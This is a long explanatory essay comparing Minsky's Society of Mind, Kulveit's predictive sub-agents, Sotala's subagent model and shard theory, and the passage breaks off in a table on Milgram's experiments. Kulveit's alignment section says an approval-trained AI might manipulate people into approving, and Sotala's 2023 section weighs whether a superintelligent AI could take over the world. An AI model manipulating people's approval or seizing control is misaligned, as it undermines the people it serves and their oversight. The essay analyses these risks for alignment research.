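# Kaj Sotala's multiagent model of mind compared with shard theory, Kulveit's predictive sub-agents and Minsky's Society of Mind

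## Minsky and Kulveit on the mind as a group of parts

Multi-part theories of mind hold that a person is a collection of processes that compete and combine, with none of them permanently in charge. Four versions of the idea come from people who work on artificial intelligence. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research at MIT, published the oldest, *The Society of Mind*, in 1986. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), an essay by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, builds on a theory from neuroscience. Kaj Sotala began a series of essays on multiagent models of mind in 2019, and Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022. The four accounts differ on what a part is, what activates it, whether it has its own picture of the world, and how the mind settles conflicts between parts.

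### The single-agent view

All four accounts reject the idea that a person is one agent with one goal. Economists and AI researchers usually express that idea with a utility function, a single fixed ranking that gives each outcome a number. For each action, a perfectly consistent agent multiplies the probability of every outcome given that action by the outcome's utility and adds up the results, then takes the action with the largest sum. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if by this rule.

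Kulveit wrote his essay partly out of annoyance at how much AI research starts from the picture of a unified mind that roughly maximises a utility function over states of the world. He thinks this is a poor model of humans and not the best way to think about AI either, though he grants that maximising utility is still a rule for how people ought to choose. Minsky attacks the slightly different belief in a central Self that watches the senses as if on a screen and then decides what to do. Such a Self would need a mind of its own, with another watcher inside it, and so on without end. He allows that people have good practical reasons to think of themselves as single, since each has one body and most find it hard to think two similar thoughts at once. A reader could accept Minsky's point and still believe that all the parts together behave like a maximiser, so Kulveit needs a further argument.

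Three other terms matter for all four accounts. A world model is a learned representation that a brain or program uses to predict what will happen. Prediction error is the difference between that prediction and the sensory input that follows. Reinforcement strengthens the thoughts or actions that led to reward, so that they recur in similar contexts.

### Minsky's agents and agencies

Minsky's rule is that no part of the mind may itself be intelligent. A theory that breaks this rule resembles the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside. So whenever a part has to do something complicated, Minsky replaces it with a group of simpler parts.

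Minsky's main example is a child stacking blocks. An agent called Builder switches on three others, Begin, Add and End. Add in turn switches on Find, Get and Put, which call on See, Move, Grasp and Release. Builder itself contains no knowledge of towers and only turns other agents on and off. Minsky calls it an agent when he considers it alone, and an agency when he considers it together with everything it sets going, because that whole system can build towers. The example grew out of a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students made at MIT in the late 1960s by connecting a mechanical hand and a television camera to a computer. They had to write hundreds of small programs before it could build with blocks. Even keeping it from reusing blocks already in the tower was hard.

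The hierarchy is less strict than the tower example suggests. See may need Move to push aside a block that hides another, while Move needs See to check that the path is clear, so each works for the other at the same time.

Minsky illustrates conflict with Wrecker, an agent that likes to knock towers down. Suppose Play-with-Blocks has activated both Wrecker, which is ready to smash the tower, and Builder, which would add another block. Minsky assumes that low-level agents know too little to negotiate, so their quarrel weakens the agent above them. Play-with-Blocks loses some of its power to hold off Play-with-Dolls, and if the quarrel lasts, Play itself weakens until Eat or Sleep takes over. He calls this the Principle of Noncompromise: the longer an agent's subordinates fight, the weaker it becomes against its own rivals. The losing agents may stay active, which is one of his explanations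 for why a child called to bed kicks the tower over, since Play no longer restrains Wrecker and Wrecker needs only one kick.

Minsky's Principle of Noncompromise is an assumption about how the simplest parts of the mind behave. He cites no experiment for it, but supports it with everyday experience, such as how easily small distractions interrupt work that has started to go badly. He makes an exception for larger agencies. In a real child, he says, the agencies for building and wrecking might learn to bargain, with Wrecker waiting for one more block in return for a louder crash.

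The mind also needs a way to bring the same agents back together when an old problem returns. Minsky (1979) proposed one in *K-Lines*, an MIT memo, and later developed it in the book. A K-line, short for "knowledge-line", is an agent that attaches itself to whichever other agents are active when a person solves a problem or has a good idea. Activating the K-line later reactivates those agents and puts the person into something like the earlier state of mind. The book's section on K-lines illustrates this with an example from Kenneth Haase, then a student at MIT. Someone about to repair a bicycle first smears red paint on their hands, so that every tool they use gets a red mark. Next time, they take out all the red tools at once. If they use a different colour for each kind of job, some tools collect several colours, just as one agent can belong to many K-lines.

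The paint would also mark a wrench that turned out not to fit. Minsky admits that K-lines need a cleverer policy than attaching to everything in use. Any theory of reinforcement has the same difficulty in deciding what earned the reward. Copying the past too exactly would also cause problems. A child who once learned to build towers and now wants to build a house can reuse Find, Get and Put, but has less use for the old goal or the skill of gripping small blocks. Minsky therefore has K-lines attach firmly to agents at a middle level of detail and only weakly to those above and below, so that present circumstances can easily override the weak attachments. New K-lines can also attach to old ones. A memory of Jack flying a kite can consist mostly of links to the K-lines for Jack, flying and kites, which saves connections but loses some of what the scene looked like.

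K-lines can also conflict. A small white ball is easy to imagine because size, colour and shape involve separate groups of agents. Trying to imagine a round square makes two K-lines compete for the same agents, and if neither wins soon, the mind may have no definite shape to imagine.

### Work, Anger and Sleep

The best-known conflict in *The Society of Mind* is one of Minsky's own. He was trying to concentrate on a problem and getting sleepy when he imagined that a competitor, "Professor Challenger", was about to solve it. An angry wish to beat Challenger kept him working for a while, though the problem had never interested Challenger.

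Minsky explains the episode in terms of three agencies: Work, Sleep and Anger. Work was losing to Sleep. Anger tends to counter Sleep, but Work can't switch Anger on directly. Work can bring up a memory or a fantasy, though, and the thought of Challenger winning was enough to arouse Anger, which held Sleep back.

Minsky argues that if Work could turn off Sleep, people would quickly wear out their bodies, and if it could switch on Anger at will, they would be fighting all the time. A species that could turn off hunger or pain would soon die out. He concludes that evolution must have removed the direct connections, so that each agency can influence the others only by roundabout routes, and that fantasies provide some of those routes. The same reasoning explains why people try to bribe themselves with promises of free time, and why they often cheat on the bargain. Sotala later reprinted the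 passage in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*.

In the following chapter, Minsky doubts that Work came first. The wish to work and the annoyance with Challenger were probably mixed from the start, each strengthening the other, since finishing the work would also hurt the rival. The real Challenger had some part in it too. According to the book's *Glossary and Bibliography*, he was a real rival whom Minsky disguised as a character from Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Lost World*. Minsky retold the story in the section *Emotional Exploitation* of a later book, *The Emotion Machine*, adding that the man was a close friend from a totally different field, with whom he had recently argued.

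This evidence is one man's memory of one afternoon. Minsky bases the claim about evolution on what would go wrong if direct control existed, and he cites no finding about the brain that shows the connections are missing. His argument still supports the weaker claim that we should expect some limit on direct control, because a mind in which any one part could silence the others would be dangerous to its owner.

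### Kulveit's predictive sub-agents

Kulveit found Minsky's agents often too simple, close in complexity to the logic gates of a computer chip. He thought psychologists make the opposite mistake, because their subpersonalities are almost complete human beings, and explaining a human as a group of humans does little to help describe the mind formally. Minsky would have agreed with the second complaint, since he makes the same point about the man in the chess machine. The first complaint fits Builder and Add better than it fits Work, which picks out the right fantasy to rouse Anger. But Minsky explains step by step how Builder works, and he doesn't do this for Work in the Challenger passage.

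Kulveit wanted parts of intermediate size, and he looked for them in predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and works to reduce prediction error. He presents the result as a best guess and warns that he has no formal training in neuroscience.

The model begins with perception. In Daniel Filan's 2024 interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit explained that the brain runs a world model that predicts what each receptor is about to register, and that only the difference between prediction and input travels up through the layers of processing. On an older view, signals from the eye travel inward through these layers, which turn them into more and more abstract descriptions.

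Active inference extends this to action. If a man predicts that he will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds but isn't holding one now, his brain can reduce the error by revising the prediction or by moving his hand to the cup. Abstract layers predict the rough movement, and lower layers fill in the detail, down to how far particular muscle fibres should contract.

The model so far doesn't explain why a person would want tea. Kulveit told Filan that such a system, left to itself, would explore a little and then try to make its surroundings more predictable. The usual solution is to add a "fixed prior", a name he thinks is unfortunate. For example, evolution sets an expected body temperature that being cold can't revise, so a person can reduce the error only by getting warmer. Genes can hold far too little information to specify a career, but they may hold enough to set priors for food,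 mating, bodily integrity and perhaps status. The rest is learned. A person who finds that they usually wear a sweater in cold weather comes to expect one when going outside and picks it up on the way out, so the belief has become something like a goal.

In Kulveit's 2018 model, a sub-agent is a subsystem that tracks one variable, predicts a desirable value for it, and signals prediction error when the actual value differs. The variable may be simple, like hunger, or take a lot of computation to track, like social status. Kulveit suspects that these subsystems pursue their targets much as a maximiser would. But they sit deep inside the layers of prediction and work with abstract variables, with no direct contact with people or objects. They may compete with one another, and some may have enough computing power to model the others, resulting in what Kulveit describes as a game-theoretic mess.

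He uses this to argue against a single utility function for the whole person. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If an observer treats a series of such games as the choices of one agent, that agent will sometimes "choose" mutual defection even though both players prefer mutual cooperation, so its choices need not fit any sensible ranking. Sub-agents can get stuck in the same way in a non-cooperative Nash equilibrium, where no party can do better by changing only its own move.

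People are more consistent in some areas than in others. In the model, this happens because behaviour comes closer to the rule of von Neumann and Morgenstern when one sub-agent is mostly in control, or when several manage to bargain. Kulveit's example is that someone may trade stocks and money quite consistently, but swap money, free time and friendship at very different rates on different occasions.

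In the comments under the post, Kulveit broke his case into steps and said how confident he was in most of them.

| Claim | Credence | Kulveit's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive processing describes perception | 0.95 | It makes predictions that match data and experience |
| Active inference is a basic design of the brain | 0.6 | The theory is elegant, and people can simulate actions inwardly |
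| Limited computing power (bounded rationality) is a key ingredient | 0.99 | Most biases follow from it |
| Karl Friston's account of goals is complete | 0.1 | Kulveit finds it unsatisfactory |
| The model links predictive processing to multi-agent theories of mind | 0.8 | Psychotherapy, meditation, and people who act against themselves |

Friston, the neuroscientist who started active inference, derives goals from an organism's need to stay within a limited range of states to survive, as a fish must stay in water. Kulveit himself proposes that evolution inserted goal-directed parts into the predictive machinery, but he gives no separate number for this proposal.

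### Beliefs, motives and four kinds of alignment

If Kulveit's model is right, a person's values cannot be separated from their beliefs, because a sub-agent affects the world only through layers of prediction that are full of beliefs. Kulveit gives the example of someone whose world model strongly predicts failure and suffering. That person may act to bring about the failure, because doing so reduces prediction error. An AI that inferred values from this behaviour could conclude that the person wanted to fail. Values may also lose their meaning in situations that a person's world model does not cover, since the concepts that define those values no longer apply.

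This is a practical problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. Kulveit distinguishes four things that aligning an AI with a divided person could mean:

- The AI follows what the person ends up approving, without putting questions to them. Only the result of the inner contest then counts, and a very capable system might learn to manipulate people into approval.
- The AI asks questions, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine learns a person's goals by interacting with them. Different questions can strengthen different sub-agents, so the AI gains influence over which of them answers.
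- The AI models the whole person, including the way the parts reach a decision. A detailed enough model might itself be able to suffer. With more computing power, some parts might also grow faster than others and change the outcome.
- The AI simply tries to do what the person wants, and has to work out for itself what that means. It may settle on one part of the mind, and several parts might serve equally well. Kulveit also finds it hard to see how anyone would check that a system had this property.

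The difference between the first two can disappear in practice. An AI that learns from approval can act to draw a reaction from one part of the person, which amounts to asking a question.

Kulveit also warns about methods that consult only the conscious, talking part of the mind. Much of what that part does is explain behaviour to other people, so an AI might learn a society's norms and miss much of what the person cares about. However, he expects the sub-agents to agree easily on some things, such as not dying a horrible death. He trusts the research questions that come out of the model more than its details.

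### The objection to predictive processing

One commenter agreed with most of Kulveit's conclusions but disputed the reasoning behind them. The commenter argued that the claim that people behave like groups of agents doesn't depend on predictive processing. The commenter also saw no special difficulty about goals in the theory, since at least one version of active inference exactly reproduces the planning of a perfect utility maximiser. Beliefs and motives, the commenter added, are also entangled in standard decision theory, where Jeffrey-Bolker rotation lets different combinations of probabilities and utilities produce the same choices. Finally, the commenter saw an advantage in the multi-agent picture. If each part has its own utility function, an AI could serve them all, provided somebody finds a fair way to divide the benefits.

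Kulveit replied that the commenter had the picture wrong. Predictive processing in the narrow sense concerns only perception and includes no goals. Active inference adds action but still doesn't explain motives. His sub-agents appear only once evolution has added targets, such as not being hungry, and those targets begin to interact. He said Jeffrey-Bolker rotation is a more limited problem because it preserves the structure of the decision.

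The two also argued over what the theory predicts. Kulveit's boldest suggestion was that people lean towards actions that prove their models right, even when the actions harm them. The commenter thought social life could explain this, since people benefit socially from being seen to be right, and proposed a test on animals that live alone. An experimenter would make an animal believe it was doing worse at a task than it was, and then correct the feedback. An animal driven by prediction error might first drop to the level it had wrongly believed it was at, and then try to improve. The commenter conceded that this result could have other causes and added that humans seek out novelty more than a drive to avoid surprise would suggest.

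The objection looks right about conflict between parts, since the prisoner's dilemma argument works for any parts with separate targets, however they compute. Kulveit was more confident in the multi-agent link than in active inference, and said that questions about how sub-agents grow in power arise even without active inference. Predictive processing contributes more elsewhere in the model. It explains what a sub-agent consists of, which Minsky left open for agencies like Work, and provides a mechanism by which an expectation can become a goal. It is still disputed whether human brains use that mechanism. In 2024 Kulveit told Filan that neuroscientists largely accepted predictive processing for perception, but that active inference remained controversial.

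Kulveit has since made groups of agents his main subject. He co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which studies systems that contain both humans and AIs, and his later work is on hierarchical agency, meaning agents made of other agents. The November 2024 essay *Hierarchical Agency: A Missing Piece in AI Alignment* links back to the 2018 post.

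## Sotala's subagents and how they compete

Kulveit explained what a sub-agent could consist of, but said less about how the brain chooses between sub-agents that push for different actions. Sotala's essays are largely about that choice. He is an emotion coach and writer, and was previously a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and at what is now the Center on Long-Term Risk. By "subagent" he means a subsystem of the mind that pushes for some behaviour. It may plan or only run a habit.

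Sotala wants to explain why people keep doing things they know are foolish. In a 2022 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *How many minds do you have?*, he gave the example of a couple who keep having the same stupid argument. One of them resolves to be smarter about it next time, but they fall into the same pattern again. But people also correct themselves easily. Someone who learns that doing the daily chores in another order would save time will probably just say "oh" and switch. In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala uses "coherence" to mean readily switching to a better strategy after becoming aware of it, and asks when a group of subagents is coherent and when it isn't.

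### The workspace and the robot

Sotala's first source is global workspace theory, an influential theory of consciousness. In this theory, many specialised brain systems work in parallel, linked by a workspace of very limited capacity. A person is conscious of whatever is in the workspace, in the sense that they could report it. The systems compete to put things there, and whatever gets in reaches all of them. If a friend suddenly sounds angry, for example, a system that watches for threats can pick this up from the workspace and make the listener anxious.

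The second source is Internal Family Systems (IFS), a school of psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz developed. IFS therapists speak of exiles, which hold painful memories, and of managers, which try to keep the exiles out of consciousness. Once an exile has surfaced, firefighters numb the pain or distract from it. After a romantic rejection, a manager might stop someone from asking anyone else out, and a firefighter might make them drink. Managers and firefighters are both protectors, parts that block behaviour resembling what once led to harm.

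Sotala at first thought IFS was nonsense. In *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* (January 2019), he tried to make it plausible by designing an imaginary robot. The robot learns by trial and error, but some errors would destroy it, so it keeps a permanent memory of situations that came just before a catastrophe. A "fear model" trained on those memories raises an alarm when the robot is about to touch a hot stove. A manager learns which actions would set off the alarm and blocks them in advance, while a firefighter gets the robot away once the alarm starts.

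All these subagents vote on what enters the workspace. At each step the robot picks one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its votes. An intention leads to action only if it stays in the workspace for several steps. A default planning subagent, which looks for the greatest reward, has few votes.

The subagents cannot detect one another directly, but they can still form alliances. If a curious subagent proposes poking the stove, a manager may learn to vote for the planner's proposal to cook dinner, because that keeps the robot from poking the stove. A manager can also vote for any distraction, which makes the robot seem forgetful. Because managers learn to keep the fear model quiet, one may even block thoughts about the danger, which does not make the robot safer.

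The robot shows that parts like those in IFS could arise from ordinary learning but, as Sotala acknowledged, not that human brains contain them. He also warned that peer-reviewed evidence for IFS was scarce, apart from a few pilot studies. He trusted IFS mainly because it had helped him and people he knew, and because it predicted things he had already noticed.

### Bids and the phone habit

In March 2019 Sotala added a mechanism from the neuroscience of action selection. Brain systems often produce conflicting motor commands, and only one can control the muscles at a time. Neuroscientists think the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, settle the conflict. In a model by Peter Redgrave and others, each system sends the basal ganglia a bid for or against an action. Loops running back from the basal ganglia let one system's bid inhibit other systems until one action is dominant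 enough to go ahead.

Sotala illustrates this with a meal in Jurassic Park. While the diner eats, the hunger system's successful bids inhibit the threat system, so the diner doesn't leap up in panic for no reason. When two velociraptors come through the window, the threat system becomes much more active and bids to run away. That bid inhibits the hunger system, which makes the threat bid relatively stronger, and the diner runs. The robot's lottery has no such loops, but Sotala later said it was still a fair description of a winner-take-all contest that involves some chance.

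Sotala's main example is the habit of checking his phone. Boredom is the cue, looking at social media is the behaviour, and seeing something interesting is the reward. On reflection, he thinks he was better off when boredom made his mind wander, since that gave him ideas and motivation. But each interesting post still reinforces the habit. Suppose he decides to respond to boredom by smiling, noticing pleasant sensations in his body and letting his mind wander.

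At first the old habit usually wins. Boredom enters consciousness, the circuit for the habit produces an intention to look at the phone, and he picks it up before he remembers the plan. He has to practise noticing the intention, and some programmes for changing behaviour spend several weeks on this alone. Once the intention is in consciousness, a goal-directed subagent can respond with a bid for smiling. If he finds that smiling feels better in the long run, reinforcement builds a new circuit that sends its own bids whenever he is bored. Learning in the basal ganglia gives those bids more and more weight, until the new habit wins without the goal-directed subagent's support.

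The model also explains why people psych themselves up. Someone who imagines becoming strong and healthy may activate additional subsystems that bid for exercise, but only to the extent that they believe exercise will have that result.

### Habitual and goal-directed control

In a 2010 review that Sotala quotes at length, Redgrave and colleagues distinguished two ways of choosing actions. Goal-directed control compares predicted outcomes, which is flexible but slow. Habitual control runs a trained response to a cue, which is fast and takes little computation. An experienced driver can steer by habit while talking, but if someone steps into the road, the driver has to switch to goal-directed control, which takes time.

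Long training and stress both favour habit. Rats under chronic stress stop adjusting their responses when the value of the outcome changes. The pattern of rewards matters too. Animals that get food after a fixed number of responses tend to stay goal-directed, because the food plainly depends on what they do, while animals that get it for the first response after a certain period tend towards habit.

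Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain tracks how uncertain each system's predictions are, and that the system with the more accurate predictions controls behavior. Sotala extends the idea to subagents in general. A further learning process might record which subagents predict best in each kind of situation and give their bids extra weight.

This fits Sotala's experience that he can drop even an old habit quickly when the new one is clearly better. He may lapse a few times, but the feedback soon favours the goal-directed system. Change is hard when it is uncertain which option is better. Unhealthy food has tasted good every time, while he has only read about the studies that count against it. Distant rewards may never arrive. Using his phone is usually worse than daydreaming, but it occasionally leads him to an article that gives him a new idea, and it distracts him well from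 uncomfortable thoughts. In such cases the brain falls back on whatever has worked before. Sotala expects this to happen even more in a bad mood, which he takes as a sign that things are going worse than expected and that it is a poor time to experiment.

### Eric's protectors

Habits are one obstacle to change. Sotala illustrates the other with Eric, an invented character who grew up in a home where disagreeing with people was unsafe. Eric developed a protector that makes him agree to whatever others ask. As an adult, he says yes to so much that he has no time for his own needs, but saying no still feels dangerous. A second protector therefore keeps him out of situations where people might ask him for things. When that isn't enough, a third brings on exhaustion and depression, which give him a socially acceptable reason for breaking his promises. People eventually stop asking him to do anything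 important.

The default planner might eventually have found a better solution, but any protector can overrule it, and it can't directly access what the protectors are trying to prevent. Waiting for the planner could be dangerous, so the mind adds another protector to deal with the harm the last one causes. Sotala compares the result to a "spaghetti tower", a term from the blogger eukaryote. The tower works well enough for most people and leaves them with a few minor neuroses. In a very punishing environment, or in a new one that the tower doesn't suit, one protector sets off the next, leaving almost no room for planning.

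The mind can also revisit the memory that created a protector. If Eric absorbs that refusing a request no longer gets him punished, the protector can relax. One reader doubted that this ability had evolved, since a rabbit is unlikely to reinterpret its past and its old alarms might simply fade. Another replied that researchers first discovered in rats that recalling a memory opens it to change, a process called memory reconsolidation.

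### Weighted bids and expected utility

According to Sotala, protectors usually win because their bids carry extra weight. In an example with invented numbers, a colleague asks Eric for a favour, and each subagent's bid is its confidence multiplied by its weight. The planner is 90% confident that refusing is best and has a weight of 1, so it bids 0.9 for refusing. A protector sees only a 40% chance that refusing will end in disaster, but it has a weight of 3, so it bids 1.2 against refusing, and Eric says yes. If a few harmless refusals lowered the protector's estimate to 20%, its bid would drop to 0.6 and Eric would refuse.

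Sotala claims that such a contest amounts to an implicit expected-utility calculation. The bids reflect probabilities, the weights reflect how much is at stake, and evolution and culture have set the weights in ways that serve genetic fitness on average.

The invented case shows that Eric only loosely resembles a maximiser. A consistent agent would first settle on one probability of disaster. Suppose refusing is worth 1 to Eric if it goes well and −3 if it ends in disaster. With a 10% chance of disaster, refusing has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so he should refuse. With a 40% chance, it is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so he should agree. The bidding system adds the gain from the planner's optimistic estimate to the loss from the protector's pessimistic one and gets 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, which is not the expected value at either probability. Eric's choices will therefore resemble a maximiser's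 only to the extent that his subagents share what they know. Even then, weights that served his ancestors' fitness may not serve his own interests.

### Akrasia as disagreement

Sotala explains akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement, as disagreement among subagents. If a man says he knows he should stop checking his phone but keeps doing it, then on this view only some of his subsystems predict that stopping would be better. Others remain unconvinced, so the system as a whole doesn't really know it and keeps the old behaviour. He can change only if the whole system assigns a high enough probability to the new behaviour being better, no heavily weighted subagent blocks it, and he has enough slack in his life to try it out.

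If the only evidence for a bid's strength is what the person did, this explanation merely redescribes the failure. Every lapse would be taken to show that the opposing bid was stronger, so no behaviour could count against the model. The model explains more when a bid's strength depends on something an experimenter can measure separately. It implies that habits should be easier to change when the new behaviour brings quick, reliable benefits, and harder to change under stress or after long training. It also implies that picturing a goal should help only people who believe the behaviour leads to it. Research on habits supports the predictions about stress and training. For the others, Sotala relies mostly on his own experience.

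That research also poses a problem for Sotala's use of the word "disagreement". When a stressed rat keeps responding after the outcome has lost its value, its behaviour doesn't suggest that one of its subsystems still rates the outcome highly. The habit may contain no estimate of the outcome. Sotala treats a strong habit as accumulated evidence that the behaviour works, which describes fairly well how the habit formed, but such a habit can only loosely be said to disagree. The word fits Eric better, because his protector does predict what refusing will lead to.

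In the Clearer Thinking interview, Sotala also granted that there is no sharp line between his model and one with a single agent whose goals shift with the situation. He finds the multi-part description more useful for cases like the couple's argument, where someone knew beforehand what they wanted and then did something else.

### How learned rules can look like a plan

Protectors seem to scheme, which raises Minsky's worry about the man hidden in the chess machine. Sotala (2019) answers this worry in *Subagents, neural Turing machines, thought selection, and blindspots*, using a model by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues. To multiply 12 by 13, a person might work out 10 × 12, hold the 120 in memory, work out 3 × 12, and add the 36. In the model, each step is a production rule, an if-then rule that responds to something in consciousness and changes what is there. Groups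 of neurons gather evidence for different rules, and the first group to reach its threshold triggers its rule. If the result is good, learning strengthens the connections that triggered the rule.

The idea of a threshold comes from experiments on simple decisions. People watch dots on a screen, some of which move in the same direction, and report that direction. They answer faster when the motion is easier to see. If an experimenter tells them, even falsely, that they are doing worse than most others, they become cautious and wait for more evidence. Dehaene's group applied the same kind of mechanism to the choice of thoughts, and Sotala himself extended it to the parts that therapists describe.

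If a person's anger often leads to harm, their brain can learn rules that change the contents of consciousness before anger takes hold. Each time this avoids trouble, the rules become more likely to fire. To a therapist, this looks like a protector that has locked away an angry part. Sotala also quotes the blogger Hazard, who was upset on a camping trip because half the food had been left behind. Unable to fix the problem, Hazard stopped feeling upset and took pride in this self-control. In Sotala's reading, the relief and the pride both rewarded blocking the feeling, until the blocking became automatic and Hazard could no longer notice it. Such a blind spot tends to persist because the less pleasant explanation never gets selected as a thought.

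Thresholds may also explain why inner arguments get stuck. For example, someone deciding whether to trust a friend in a risky venture may have one subagent that believes allies are important and another that believes betrayal would be terrible and the friend seems unreliable. Either could push the decision over the threshold before the other has presented its evidence, so they keep interrupting each other. If the person commits to not deciding until both have presented all their evidence, neither needs to interrupt.

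### Sotala's later statements

Later in 2019, a critic objected that dividing people into lots of mini-people isn't a reduction. Sotala largely agreed. He said learned rules explained more than dedicated agents did, and that he would now write his first essay on IFS differently. But he thought the two accounts differed mostly in wording. "A manager scans for threats" and "a stored record of cues triggers a response" can describe the same mechanism, and the second description includes how it works.

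By 2022 the rules had become his standard explanation. Sotala (2022), in *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"*, describes parts as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times. In a case he takes from an IFS book, a client had a "confuser" part that distracted them from unpleasant thoughts. Sotala thinks the client probably once happened to become confused while uncomfortable, the discomfort faded, and a learning system then learned to repeat the confusion. He doubts that the client's brain contained an agent trying to confuse them.

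He still keeps some of the therapists' language. If the client learned the trick at six, the brain may have stored it with other feelings and thoughts from that time, so in a sense the therapist really is talking to a six-year-old. He also thinks the therapy works better when people treat their parts as real individuals. Compassion for a lonely child can bring the experience of being cared for into a memory of not being cared for, and so change what the person learned from it. About a year later, he told a reader that he had added details to his model but still agreed with the general picture.

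In December 2023 Sotala applied the model to artificial minds. Others had argued that any sufficiently complex system is too divided to pursue a single goal, so people should worry less about one AI taking over the world. He partly agreed. An AI might give most of its priority to a subsystem for nanotechnology, which then keeps working on theoretical details long after they stop mattering to the AI's plans. If the other subsystems can't change the priorities, the AI can't redirect its effort. If they can, each has an incentive to seize control of the priorities, which is the danger Minsky saw in direct control. Sotala therefore thought it less likely that the first superintelligent AI would take over the world. But this did little to reassure him, because AIs could become far more unified than humans, and with enough developers trying to build such an AI, one would eventually succeed.

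One reader suggested that training might merge an AI's subagents into one. Sotala replied that training could remove outright contradictions between them, but that specialised subsystems would still be more efficient than a single one. In that exchange he counted every memory network with its own considerations as a subagent, a much broader use of the word than his robot's managers and firefighters suggest.

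## How shard theory says values form

Sotala mostly describes adults whose parts are already in place, while Quintin Pope and Alex Turner start with a newborn and ask where the parts come from. When they proposed shard theory, Pope was a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University and Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a sequence of online essays, argues that values grow out of a few crude rewards through ordinary learning, and that genes don't specify them one by one.

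### Three assumptions about the brain

Pope and Turner assume that the cortex starts out locally random. Genes set its large-scale layout, but the fine connections are mostly random at birth, so a person has to learn almost everything the cortex later does. They also assume that the brain gradually builds its world model by learning to predict, much as in predictive processing. Finally, they assume that the brain learns by reinforcement, with rewards coming from genetically specified circuits in the brainstem and midbrain that respond to simple signals.

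In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner uses the first assumption to argue that genes can't directly make anyone afraid of death, or build a detector for thoughts about family, status or sunk costs. To do so, they would have to specify a circuit that finds the relevant concepts in a human brain. Turner compares this to engineers trying to make an AI value trees. Before training, they can't write a program that will find the AI's concept of a tree, because nobody knows where the network will store it or in what form. Genes can specify a circuit that responds to cute faces, though, since signals from the eye arrive by predictable routes.

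Turner first gave a 4% chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought, and raised it to 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He then lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s argument that chicks' pecking, which looks innate, develops from movements they make inside the egg.

A shard is the set of context-activated influences on decisions that grew out of similar past reinforcement, and each of its components is a subshard. "Context" means the inputs reaching a brain circuit at a given moment, including thoughts and feelings. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary, gives the example of seeing a friend smile. The smile triggers reward, which forms a friendship shard by strengthening the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke.

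Pope and Turner use "value" for any contextual influence on decisions, including the pull of a nearby donut, though they admit that few people would list donuts among their values. One reader objected that philosophers would call this a desire, since people can believe something is good without being moved to pursue it. Pope and Turner replied that a belief that never affects what an agent does is not a value in the sense that matters for AI alignment.

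### How a baby comes to value juice

The main example in "The shard theory of human values" is a baby with a reward circuit that responds to sugar when the baby is hungry. The paper calls this story speculative, but the example shows how a shard could form.

The baby happens to pick up a pouch of apple juice and sips from it. The taste triggers reward, and the brain strengthens whatever produced the sip. After some repetition, the baby reflexively moves an arm towards a juice pouch when one is in the middle of its visual field. The reflex doesn't help when the juice is out of sight.

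Meanwhile, the baby has been building a simple world model through prediction, and she can now represent juice as being behind her. One day she happens to turn around and see the pouch, and her old reflex makes her grab it and drink. The reward strengthens the grabbing, and it also strengthens turning around when her world model places juice behind her. Her juice-seeking, which used to depend on seeing juice, can now be triggered by her concept of juice.

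Rudimentary planning develops in the same way. The baby can already predict what her movements will do, so reinforcement can strengthen a rule such as "if this movement should bring a pouch into view, make it". By now she has other shards too, and they conflict. A baby who turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice gets neither, so learning favours coherent plans. The shards combine through a process that Pope and Turner describe as bidding. The juice-shard supports plans that the world model predicts will end in drinking juice, and may oppose plans that won't.

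### Juice or reward

Pope and Turner think the baby is unlikely to end up wanting reward itself, even though reward created the juice-shard, because reinforcement strengthens only the computations that took part in producing the result. The baby turned and grabbed because of something she represented as juice. She never chose an action because she predicted that it would activate her sugar circuit, so there was no such rule to strengthen. Turner made the same point to a reader who took shards to be predictions of reward. In Turner's account, a cake-shard exists because of past rewards from cake, and it affects decisions most when cake is in sight.

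Shard theory also explains in this way why most people don't want to wirehead, that is, to stimulate their own reward circuit directly. An adult who likes juice can predict that they would drink less of it with a wire in their brain, so their juice-shard bids against the wire. The theory explains why people resist changes to their values in the same way. Someone offered a pill that would make them 10% more comfortable with murder can predict that taking it would lead to more murders, and their present shards oppose that.

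The argument depends on what the brain learns first. If a learner already had a concept of its own reward and had acted on it successfully, the same process would strengthen the pursuit of reward. Pope and Turner conjecture that human brains reliably learn about objects like juice first. This is plausible for babies, but the juice example can't show that it holds for every learner.

### Altruism and obedience

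According to the theory, a shard is most active in contexts that resemble those in which reinforcement built it. Pope and Turner use this to explain why most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning nearby, though few donate the price of the shoes to save a child far away. People learned to help children mostly through rewards they received in face-to-face encounters, perhaps through an inborn response to smiles. Seeing a child in danger therefore strongly activates the shard for helping children. Knowing that such a child exists activates it less, and knowing that people are suffering somewhere activates it even less. The explanation does not require an inborn mechanism that measures how far away a stranger is.

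Pope and Turner apply the same idea to Stanley Milgram's experiments of 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told each participant to give a "learner", played by an actor, increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. On their account, parents and teachers reinforce obedience throughout childhood, so the resulting shards are especially active in front of an authority figure. Milgram changed the situation in 23 ways, and the share of participants who went up to 450 volts varied greatly.

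| Situation | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Participant reads out the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Standard version, with the learner's cries coming from another room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
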